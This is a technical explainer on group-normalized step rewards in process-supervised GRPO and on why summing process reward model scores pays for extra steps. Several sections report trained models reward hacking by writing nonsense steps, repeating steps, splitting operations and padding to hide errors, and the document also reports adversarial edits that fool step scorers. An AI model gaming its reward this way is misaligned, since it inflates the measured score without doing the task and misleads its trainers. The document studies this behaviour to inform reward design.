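# Group-normalized step rewards in process-supervised GRPO and how they can be exploited

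## Background: step scores, policy gradients and GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models, used mainly on mathematics and other problems where a program can check the result. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the AI company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

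The simplest form of GRPO scores only the final result. In process-supervised GRPO, a separate model scores every step of the reasoning, and the training program normalizes those scores by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. An answer with more steps receives more scores, and it is not obvious whether the normalization stops a model from earning reward by writing extra steps. Working that out requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning and of what a step score measures.

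### Rewards, baselines and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the program samples one from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is the state, and choosing the next token is an action. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that these terms fit exactly, because the next state is just the old text plus the new token.

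A reward is a number attached to something the model wrote. The return is the sum of all rewards in one answer. (Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards; training on language models usually does not.) A policy gradient method raises the expected return by moving the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(\text{token}_t \mid \text{text before it}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token and the gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ points towards parameters that make that token more probable. If $A_t$ is positive, the update pushes the token's probability up. If it is negative, the update pushes it down, and the other tokens at that position gain what it loses. Most of what follows concerns the choice of the number $A_t$.

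A token's return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. It can be used instead of the whole return because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. If an answer has three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 1, the return-to-go is 2 for tokens in the first step and 1 for tokens in the second and third steps.

Dropping the earlier rewards does not change the update on average. The probabilities at a position always sum to 1, so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the tokens the model might draw, and it still averages to zero when multiplied by any number fixed before the draw. For the same reason, subtracting such a number from the return, called a baseline, can reduce noise without changing the average update. Suppose every answer earns between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, training strongly raises the probability of every sampled token, and the difference between good and bad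 answers shows only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 makes the returns of the worse answers negative, so training lowers the probability of their tokens straight away.

The baseline is harmless only if it does not depend on the action it helps to judge. A two-token case shows why. Let the model choose A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, controlled by a single parameter $\theta$ through the logistic function. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. If the program subtracts $b_A$ after A and $b_B$ after B, the subtraction contributes

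$$-\,p(1-p)(b_A - b_B)$$

to the average update. This is zero when the two baselines are equal. With $p = 1/2$, $b_A = 2$ and $b_B = 1$ it is $-1/4$, and training drifts towards B even if both tokens earn exactly the same reward. The condition matters for step rewards because the number of steps in an answer is itself something the model chooses.

A natural baseline is the average return from the current state over everything the model might write next. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus this baseline, so it measures how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point.

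### From PPO to GRPO

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, learns to estimate it. A second network, called the value function or critic, predicts the remaining return from each partial answer. PPO compares these predictions with the actual rewards to compute an advantage for each token. It also reuses a batch of answers for several updates, which is risky once the model has moved away from the version that wrote them, so it clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Shao and colleagues note that the critic adds substantial computation because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token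 when only the last token carries a reward.

GRPO drops the critic and lets the other answers to the same question supply the baseline. For each question the model writes $G$ answers, and each receives an outcome reward $R_i$, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if not. Every token of answer $i$ then gets the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

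If four answers to a question have rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training makes every token in the two right answers more likely, including those in any bad steps, and every token in the two wrong answers less likely, including those in any good steps. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

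The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so strictly it does depend on the action. For outcome rewards this turns out not to matter. A line of algebra gives

$$R_i - \text{mean} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\bigl(R_i - \text{mean of the other } G-1 \text{ rewards}\bigr),$$

and the mean of the others is a proper baseline, since the model draws each answer independently. In the example the other three rewards average 1/3 for a right answer, and 3/4 of the remaining 2/3 is the same 0.5. So subtracting the group mean only shrinks the update by a constant factor.

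Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets in training, an effect that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. With 0/1 rewards, if a share $q$ of the answers to a question is right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. In a group of 64 answers, the size Shao and colleagues used, a single right answer would have an advantage of about 7.9.

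The full objective multiplies each token's advantage by its probability ratio, applies PPO's clipping, and averages the result over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the model was updated only once per batch of answers, so the ratio was still 1 at the update and the clipping had no effect.

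Averaging over tokens divides each token's update by the answer's length, which introduces a length bias. With an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a right answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 in one of 400 tokens. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token also shrinks as the answer gets longer. Training therefore favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may account for part of the growth in answer length during GRPO training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds some experimental support, reporting that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained on right answers alone.

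### Outcome supervision, process supervision and where step labels come from

An outcome reward is easy to compute and, with a good checker, hard to exploit. But it is sparse. A single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong, and a model can reach the right result by bad reasoning. Process supervision scores the steps instead. A rule, often just a line break, splits answer $i$ into $K_i$ steps, and a process reward model (PRM) gives step $j$ a score $r_{ij}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward of an answer as the plain sum of these scores, written $S_i$ from here on.

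In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for PRMs. Their PRM picked one of 1,860 answers to each problem in a held-out part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions, with 100 answers to choose from, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results. But they did not train the answer-writing model against the PRM. Ranking finished answers is easier for a scorer than serving as a training target, because training keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had earlier found that outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right at low labeling cost, and that process feedback helped when the reasoning itself had to be free of errors.

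A PRM is usually a language model trained further to output a probability that a step is good, given the question and the answer up to the end of that step. This training requires labeled steps, and the labels have come mainly from two sources.

One source of step labels is human annotators. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the dataset behind their PRM, by having annotators mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used labels only up to the first wrong step.

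The other source is sampling, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Math-Shepherd* to avoid the cost of annotators. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from the end of the step (they used $N = 8$), and a program checks the results. The soft label is the fraction of completions that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRM on hard labels, and the reward models in *DeepSeekMath* were trained on data built the same way.

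*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes correctness as a judgment on the steps so far and value as a forecast of success. The two labels can disagree because a strong completer can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by training PRMs on labels from different sources. It then tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first faulty step or recognize that there is none, and on picking the best of eight answers.

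| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the faulty step (average F1) | Picking the best of 8 (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave clearly the best results at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but slightly the worst at picking answers. So a PRM can rank answers well and still be poor at judging steps, which is the skill that process-supervised training relies on. Formal proof checking is a newer source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for ordinary written proofs on step labels grounded in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

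### A correct step and a useful one

A high step score is some evidence that a step is correct, but not proof, because a PRM is a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better) among the consequences. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that absolute step scores can reward fluent but wrong answers.

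Even a perfectly accurate correctness score would not show whether the solution needed the step. The PRM800K instructions asked annotators to make this distinction. They defined a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. In an early phase, annotators extended solutions one step at a time, and Lightman and colleagues report that they often got stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps that barely advanced the problem. Yet the researchers counted neutral as positive when scoring solutions. This made little difference to ranking (78.2% against 77.4% with their preferred way of combining scores), but it meant the score no longer distinguished steps that made progress from correct steps that did not.

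Labels from sampled completions have the same gap for a different reason. A step that only restates the question leaves the completer's chance of success unchanged. If the completer already solves the problem 90% of the time, the restatement has an expected soft label of 0.9, while a real insight that raises the chance on a harder problem from 10% to 50% gets only 0.5. With hard labels, the restatement counts as good about 94% of the time even if the completer succeeds only 30% of the time, because the probability of at least one success in eight tries is $1 - 0.7^8$. Steps like this, which are correct or harmless but don't help solve the problem, are padding steps.

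Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should be the change it makes in the chance of success, which is zero for a restatement. When they trained models on the chance of success itself, estimated with strong completers, the models ended up only rephrasing the question. However, they do not want training to punish every step that looks idle, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while searching for an answer. A scorer that evaluates one step at a time cannot easily distinguish these steps from padding.

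## How process-supervised GRPO turns step scores into token advantages

A PRM scores each step, but the policy gradient is computed with an advantage for each token. In their GRPO paper, Shao and colleagues pool the step scores of the whole group and normalize them. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards from that token onwards.

### The calculation

As before, answer $i$ has $K_i$ steps, and the PRM gives step $j$ a score $r_{ij}$. The program attaches this score to the step's last token, at position $e_{ij}$.

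All scores from all answers then go into one pool. With $N = K_1 + \dots + K_G$ steps in the group, the pooled mean and pooled standard deviation are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} r_{ij}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} (r_{ij}-\mu)^2}.$$

Each step counts once, whichever answer it comes from, so an answer with ten steps has twice the weight in $\mu$ of an answer with five. The program turns every score into a normalized step reward,

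$$\tilde r_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

and gives token $t$ of answer $i$ the sum of the normalized rewards of all steps that end at or after it:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\, e_{ij} \ge t} \tilde r_{ij}.$$

This advantage is a return-to-go computed from normalized rather than raw rewards. It includes the normalized reward for the token's own step, because that step ends at or after the token, and it is the same for all tokens within a step. Tokens in the first step get the sum of all the normalized rewards, $(S_i - K_i\mu)/\sigma$, while tokens in the last step get only the last one.

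In code, it is easiest to run through each answer backwards:

```
for each question:
    sample G answers from the current model
    for each answer i and each step j:
        r[i][j] = PRM(question, answer i up to the end of step j)
    mu, sigma = mean and standard deviation of all r[i][j]
    for each answer i:
        total = 0
        for j = K_i down to 1:
            total = total + (r[i][j] - mu) / sigma
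            set the advantage of every token in step j to total
```

The rest of the objective is the same as in ordinary GRPO, including the averaging over the tokens of each answer. If every answer had only one step, $N$ would equal $G$ and the formula would reduce to the one for outcome rewards.

Adding the same constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. A PRM whose scores all lie between 0.5 and 0.6 can therefore produce advantages as large as one that uses the whole range from 0 to 1. This helps when a PRM is badly calibrated. But if the steps in a group are all about equally good, $\sigma$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies differences that may be only noise.

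Process-supervised GRPO normalizes the step rewards, then sums them into token advantages without normalizing again. If an answer has ten steps and each step's reward is one standard deviation above the mean, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 10. In outcome-supervised GRPO, when half the answers in a group are right, every token's advantage is either +1 or −1.

### A worked example

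Take a group of two answers with three steps each. The PRM gives answer A the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and answer B the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The six scores average 0.6. Four of them lie 0.3 away from the mean and two lie on it, so $\sigma = \sqrt{0.36/6} \approx 0.245$. (Some software divides by $N-1$ by default. That would give 0.268 and make every advantage about 9% smaller.)

| Step | Score | Normalized step reward | Token advantage |
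|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| A, step 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, step 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| B, step 2 | 0.3 | −1.22 | −2.45 |
| B, step 3 | 0.3 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

The two first steps have the same score and opposite advantages. The PRM gave B's first step a fine score, but the step's advantage is a sum that also includes the rewards of the two poor steps after it. If A and B were equally long and had identical first steps, the two updates on that step would cancel, and training would treat the two answers differently only from the second step on.

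B's second and third steps also have equal scores, but training pushes the second down twice as hard because its advantage includes the third step's negative normalized score as well as its own. A's last two steps have exactly average scores, so their advantages are zero.

Without normalization, the returns-to-go would be 2.1, 1.2 and 0.6 for A, and 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3 for B. All six are positive, so training would raise the probability of every token in both answers. Centering subtracts $\mu$ once for the current step and each later one, which is 1.8 at the first step, 1.2 at the second and 0.6 at the third. These amounts are the same for A and B only because the answers have the same number of steps, so adding a padding step to one would make them differ.

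### No separate reward for the final answer

The formula does not take into account whether the final result is right. If a checker finds that A's result is wrong and B's is right, the advantages in the table do not change, and training still favors A.

Whether the final answer is correct affects the advantages only through the PRM, whose training labels come from completions checked by a program. The last step of a finished answer leaves nothing to complete, so its label is whether the answer is right. A good PRM's score for that step therefore estimates the outcome, but the PRM makes this estimate without access to the correct answer, and the score is only one of $K_i$ equally weighted scores. In a twelve-step answer, high scores on the first eleven steps can easily outweigh a low score on the last.

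Shao and colleagues write that training methods of this kind depend entirely on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on complex tasks. They say that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a human-annotated dataset, are wrong. They also expected a reward model to become outdated as the model it supervises changes, so in an iterative version of GRPO they kept retraining the reward model on the current model's answers, mixed with 10% older data. Two rounds of this improved a 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first round.

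### The original experiment and its settings

DeepSeekMath, the original paper, supports process supervision with one comparison. Shao and colleagues took a 1.3B model already trained to follow mathematical instructions, trained it further with several methods, and plotted its accuracy on two benchmarks. GRPO was more accurate with process supervision than with outcome supervision, and both beat a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers. They attribute process supervision's higher accuracy to its finer, step-aware weighting of tokens.

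The comparison appears only as curves in a figure, for one small model, without step counts or answer lengths. If the process-supervised model had started writing more steps, the plot would have changed only if those steps affected accuracy. The result suggests that step scores helped in that run, but it does not show whether the model padded its answers.

The paper lists training settings for the run that produced its main 7B model, but no separate settings for the 1.3B comparison. In the 7B run, the model wrote 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens for each question. The coefficient of the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model, was 0.04. The roughly 144,000 questions came from data related to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. This training raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The paper does not specify whether the 7B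 run used outcome or process supervision.

If the smaller run used similar values, both the length limit and the KL penalty would have restrained padding to some degree. At 50 tokens per step, the limit leaves room for about 20 steps, and padding takes up space that better-scoring steps could use. An easy problem with a 150-token solution still leaves plenty of room for padding. The limit also discourages padding less than it would under outcome supervision, where an answer cut off before reaching its result normally gets no reward. With the process formula, a truncated answer keeps the normalized rewards of the steps it finished.

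The KL penalty works on individual tokens. When the program updates the model once per batch, as it did in the 7B run, the gradient of $\log \pi$ for each token has the coefficient

$$A_{i,t} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is 0.04 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current model give to the token. Suppose training has raised the probability of some padding phrase's first token from 0.01 to 0.5. The second term is then about −0.04, a tiny correction next to an advantage of 1.22. Most of the pull comes from the other side. If the token that the reference model preferred has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01, then on the rare occasions when the model still samples it, the term is +1.96 and pushes its probability back up.

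So the KL penalty does discourage a drift into padding, but it does not depend on how the answer is divided into steps. Restating the question in a style to which the reference model already assigns high probability incurs almost no penalty. The way GRPO applies the penalty also makes it less effective at limiting length. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. These penalties add up over an answer, which may implicitly discourage long ones. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, where the original objective averages it over the answer's tokens, so a longer answer does not accumulate a larger total.

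### DeepSeek's verdict on process reward models

DeepSeek's next well-known use of GRPO dropped step scores. The company's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with simple rule-based rewards for getting the correct final result and following the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

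The report lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labeling may be unsatisfactory and manual labeling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. The report adds that these failures do not mean the approach cannot work.

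These objections apply to learned step scorers in general and don't concern normalization or the number of steps. They still matter here because the formula pools and sums rewards by step. If a step has no precise definition, a model may be able to change its rewards just by breaking its text in different places.

The settings of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would also have restricted padding much less. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of 0.001, one-fortieth of the earlier value, and a length limit of 32,768 tokens that later rose to 65,536. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 training steps, so the penalty never kept the model close to its original style for long. Answers grew much longer during training even though the model received no step rewards, so growing length alone doesn't show that a model is padding to gain them.

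In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) know of only four papers that combine GRPO with step-level rewards, including the original. They attribute the limited use of learned process reward models (PRMs) in reinforcement learning to the cost of step labels and to reward hacking. They also prove that outcome-supervised GRPO already does some step-level credit assignment when several answers begin with the same tokens. The combined update on those shared tokens is the same as if each of these answers had their average advantage there. A shared beginning that leads to a correct result more often than the group's average therefore becomes more likely, without any PRM.

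### The return of pooled step rewards in GUI agents

In 2026, pooled normalization reappeared in work on GUI agents, which are models that operate apps by reading screenshots and choosing actions such as clicks and text entries. Each action is one step, which mostly solves the problem of defining a step. A task can take 20 or more actions, so outcome rewards are especially sparse.

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, score each action after the agent has finished. An auxiliary model picks out objects on the screen that matter for the task and tracks when they appear, change or disappear. The step score $r_{ij}$ is a weighted sum of two parts: how strongly these objects are in evidence at that moment, with weight 0.4, and whether the action was a verified "key node", with weight 0.6. An action is a key node only if it establishes a relevant fact that earlier key nodes have not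 already covered. In the notation used here, the advantage of step $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \eta\,\frac{r_{ij}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$, leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero. The second fraction is the normalized step reward from the original formula, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ taken over every step of every attempt in the group. But the formula adds a separate outcome term, and it does not sum over later steps.

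*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with the same weight of 0.5 but changes the scorer. The system divides each attempt into stretches of actions that serve one subgoal, scores each action and each stretch, and multiplies each action's score by the score of its stretch. A fixed table maps judgments to numbers. An action that the scorer labels redundant gets at most 0.2 before the multiplication, compared with 1.0 for a completed milestone.

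Putting the scores of A and B into both formulas shows the difference. If A succeeds and B fails, the outcome terms are +1 and −1.

| Step | Original formula (Shao and colleagues) | Outcome term plus own step reward (Hao and colleagues; Shang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| A, step 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, step 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B, step 1 | −1.22 | −0.39 |
| B, step 2 | −2.45 | −1.61 |
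| B, step 3 | −1.22 | −1.61 |

The newer version penalizes B's good first step only lightly, because the step's own score partly offsets the failure of the whole attempt. B's second step is no longer penalized for the third. More generally, an additional step's reward goes only to its own tokens and can add to the advantage of earlier tokens only through small shifts in $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Without the sum over later steps, a step gets no credit from the scores of the steps it made possible. The GUI scorers partly compensate by scoring steps in hindsight. Hao and colleagues give the verifier relevant screenshots from anywhere in the attempt, and Shang and colleagues score an action in light of the later actions in its stretch. In the original method, the PRM scores each step from only the text so far, and the sum accounts for the step's consequences.

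Both teams report that step rewards improved results over training on outcomes alone. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, Hao and colleagues started from an 8B model that succeeded on 48.3% of tasks. Its success rate rose to 54.3% with outcome rewards and to 62.3% with their step rewards. The average number of actions fell from 21.7 before training to 21.0 with outcome rewards and 18.4 with step rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a 7B model on three desktop applications from the OSWorld benchmark, with at most 30 actions per attempt. Its success rate, averaged over three runs, was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with outcome rewards and 34.5% with their step rewards added.

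The drop in the number of actions is encouraging, but normalization alone cannot explain it. When Hao and colleagues removed the key-node part and rewarded only the visible evidence, the agent averaged 20.8 actions and succeeded on 56.0% of tasks, compared with 18.6 actions and 60.3% for the full scorer with the same auxiliary model. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from not rewarding the same progress twice. Neither team's main experiments include a run that sums the same scores over later steps, which would be needed to measure the effect of dropping the sum.

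## Why a plain sum of step scores pays for extra steps

Suppose a training program skipped the normalization and used the raw step scores as rewards. The process reward of answer $i$ would then be the plain sum $S_i = r_{i1} + \dots + r_{iK_i}$. The PRM scores each step only from the text so far, so a step added at the end leaves the earlier scores unchanged and adds its own score to the sum. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so the extra step never lowers the sum, whatever it contains. An answer with $K$ steps can get a reward of up to $K$, and only the length limit caps $K$. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for about 200 steps of five tokens.

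Subtracting an ordinary baseline does not remove the incentive to add steps. Suppose a model has finished a solution and can either stop or write one padding step that scores 0.9 and then stop. If it does each half the time, the expected remaining reward is 0.45. A critic that predicts this correctly gives padding an advantage of +0.45 and stopping an advantage of −0.45. The gap is still 0.9, so training makes stopping less likely. The extra 0.9 also enters the return-to-go of every earlier token in the answer, so training reinforces whatever led to the padding.

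The problem arises when reinforcement learning sums a PRM's step scores into a reward, not when a PRM only ranks finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues point out in *Stop Summation* (2025) that people usually rank answers by their lowest step score, which an added step can never raise. Their own training runs with summed rewards collapsed early. Summing may be part of the reason PRMs often beat outcome models at selecting answers but can suffer severe reward hacking in training, a pattern Liu, Xu and colleagues describe in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The survey attributes this pattern to noisy scores.

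The same problem appeared in a 1998 reinforcement learning experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward design. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and was not penalized for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and collected the reward again on each lap.

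### A training run with raw step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried the plain sum on a language model. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO and tested it on MATH. Their PRM started from the same model and learned from hard labels, with a larger model as the completer. Each step score had a weight of 1 and a right final answer a weight of 5. Apart from a KL penalty, the return was therefore

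$$S_i + 5c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most likely token each time | Accuracy, sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and a learned outcome model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Outcome reward and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |

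Using the sum of raw step scores as the reward left the model much worse than it was before training. The reported result understates the damage because it comes from the first epoch, and accuracy fell badly in later ones. The other trained models ran for five epochs. A learned outcome model, which adds one score per answer, made almost no difference, so the problem was not learned rewards in general. Oddly, the model trained on summed step scores did worse when it always chose its most likely token than when it sampled. Its most likely continuation may have become more padding, though this is a guess.

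The number of steps and the length of the answers both rose sharply during the run. Gao and colleagues show one answer to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which do no mathematics but scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji. The answer's total return was 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the answer must have had at least 142 steps, even if the return includes the 5 points for a correct result.

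This result is unsurprising given the weights, since six padding steps that each score 0.9 earn 5.4, more than a correct answer does. Raising the outcome weight to 50 would increase the number of padding steps needed to only 56. A model that can solve the problem can also earn both rewards by solving it first and padding afterwards.

The KL penalty did not prevent the padding either, although PPO applies it to every token and the coefficient was 0.1, more than twice the value in the main *DeepSeekMath* run. A token that is ten times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$. A step of three such tokens incurs about 0.69 but can add 0.9 to the reward. The penalty per token probably shrinks as the repetition continues, because the reference model, like other language models, tends to continue a pattern that already fills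 the context.

Later papers report similar behavior, so the evidence is not limited to one small model trained with PPO. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that when models were trained with standard PRMs, the reward climbed quickly while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), models edit videos by calling software tools, and a judge scores their individual turns. With a fixed weight on these scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward declined. The models kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result.

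### Adding the steps by hand

A training run changes many things at once. To isolate the effect of repetition, Gao and colleagues took existing solutions, lengthened them artificially and compared the returns before and after. Their printed example is a three-step solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. They altered solutions in three ways:

- **Nonsense steps:** they added steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" after the real ones.
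- **A repeated middle step:** they copied one intermediate step several times.
- **A repeated last sentence:** they restated the final answer again and again.

With raw step scores, the first two changes raised returns far above those of the original solutions. The PRM evidently did not give meaningless repetition low scores, and every copy added its score to the sum.

The researchers also tested two common corrections. Length normalization divides each step score by the number of steps $K$, so the answer's return becomes the average step score. The length penalty subtracts an amount for each step. Both could still score a repetitive solution above the original. With the length penalty, the return rose well above the original's in the first two tests. In the third test, both corrections gave the padded version a higher return when the last sentence was repeated enough times.

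### Why an average can still reward padding

An average can't grow without limit, but it can still go up. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, write out the effect of inserting $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$ into an answer whose $K$ steps average $\bar r$. If the original scores stay the same, the average changes by

$$\frac{m}{K+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Padding raises an answer's average whenever the added steps score above that average, so the answers with the lowest averages can gain the most. In the earlier worked example, answer A had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.7, and answer B had 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. Four padding steps with a score of 0.9 raise B's average to 0.73, above A's. Under the plain sum, one such step is enough, since it raises B's total from 1.5 to 2.4, while A's is 2.1.

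Some real PRMs score padding highly much more often than others. Shihab and colleagues inserted redundant restatements and checks into 4,687 solutions, leaving the final answers unchanged, and counted how often the overall score rose by more than 10%. This happened in 47.6% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 22.4% for Math-Shepherd and 1.9% for a PRM from the RLHFlow project. The 1.9% figure is weak evidence that the RLHFlow PRM resists padding, because its scores correlated only weakly with correctness to begin with. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027, so the added steps tended to score a little below the steps around them. A plain sum would still have rewarded them, because a below-average score is usually still positive.

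Padding can even hide an error. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that made a right answer wrong but raised its average score, and found dozens. In a control experiment, padding with no content or persuasive language was enough to raise the score.

These tests edited finished text, but models can also learn to exploit the same weakness during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports training runs where the average step score made up 40% of the reward and an overall verdict the other 60%. The models learned to split simple operations into excessive sub-steps, which raised the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. Both the reward and the average number of steps increased steadily. The PRM also became worse at finding errors as solutions got longer, so splitting steps also raised the reward by letting more errors go undetected.

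### Why a length penalty is hard to set

Gao and colleagues describe their length penalty as constant for each step, but their formula subtracts $k \times c$ from the score of step $k$. The penalty therefore grows with each step, and it fails differently from a constant one.

With a constant deduction $c$, the return is $S_i - cK_i$, so a padding step raises the return if its score is above $c$. At $c = 0.5$, a step with a score of 0.9 still adds 0.4, and the model can add any number of such steps. Raising $c$ to 0.95 stops this, but answer A then has a return of −0.75, while its first step alone would have −0.05, so the model does better by leaving out the rest of the solution. A fixed $c$ works only if it lies above the scores of useless steps and below those of useful ones, but the useless step "Find known numbers" scored 0.97 in the answer about the number sequence. Centering also deducts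 an amount from each step, but the group's scores determine its size.

With the growing deduction, padding eventually stops adding reward. If each padding step scores 0.9, this doesn't happen until step 90 with $c = 0.01$. With $c = 0.1$ it happens at step 9, but useful steps with the same score also stop adding reward there, which penalizes any problem that needs a long solution.

### A scoring fault and a summing fault

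Two separate faults produced the 146-point answer. The PRM gave useless steps high scores, and the sum let those scores accumulate.

The high scores come partly from the training labels. Setlur and colleagues point out that when labels are based on sampled completions, a useless step gets credit for how promising the solution already was. *PRMBench* (2025) tests for this weakness directly with a category for redundant steps, which can be removed without making the solution incorrect.

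PRMs may also reward wordiness within a step, but the evidence is mixed. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps without changing their meaning and found that PRMs scored the longer versions higher. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made similar changes and saw almost no effect on two other scorers, so this bias seems to vary between PRMs or between ways of rewriting. It would encourage longer steps rather than more steps.

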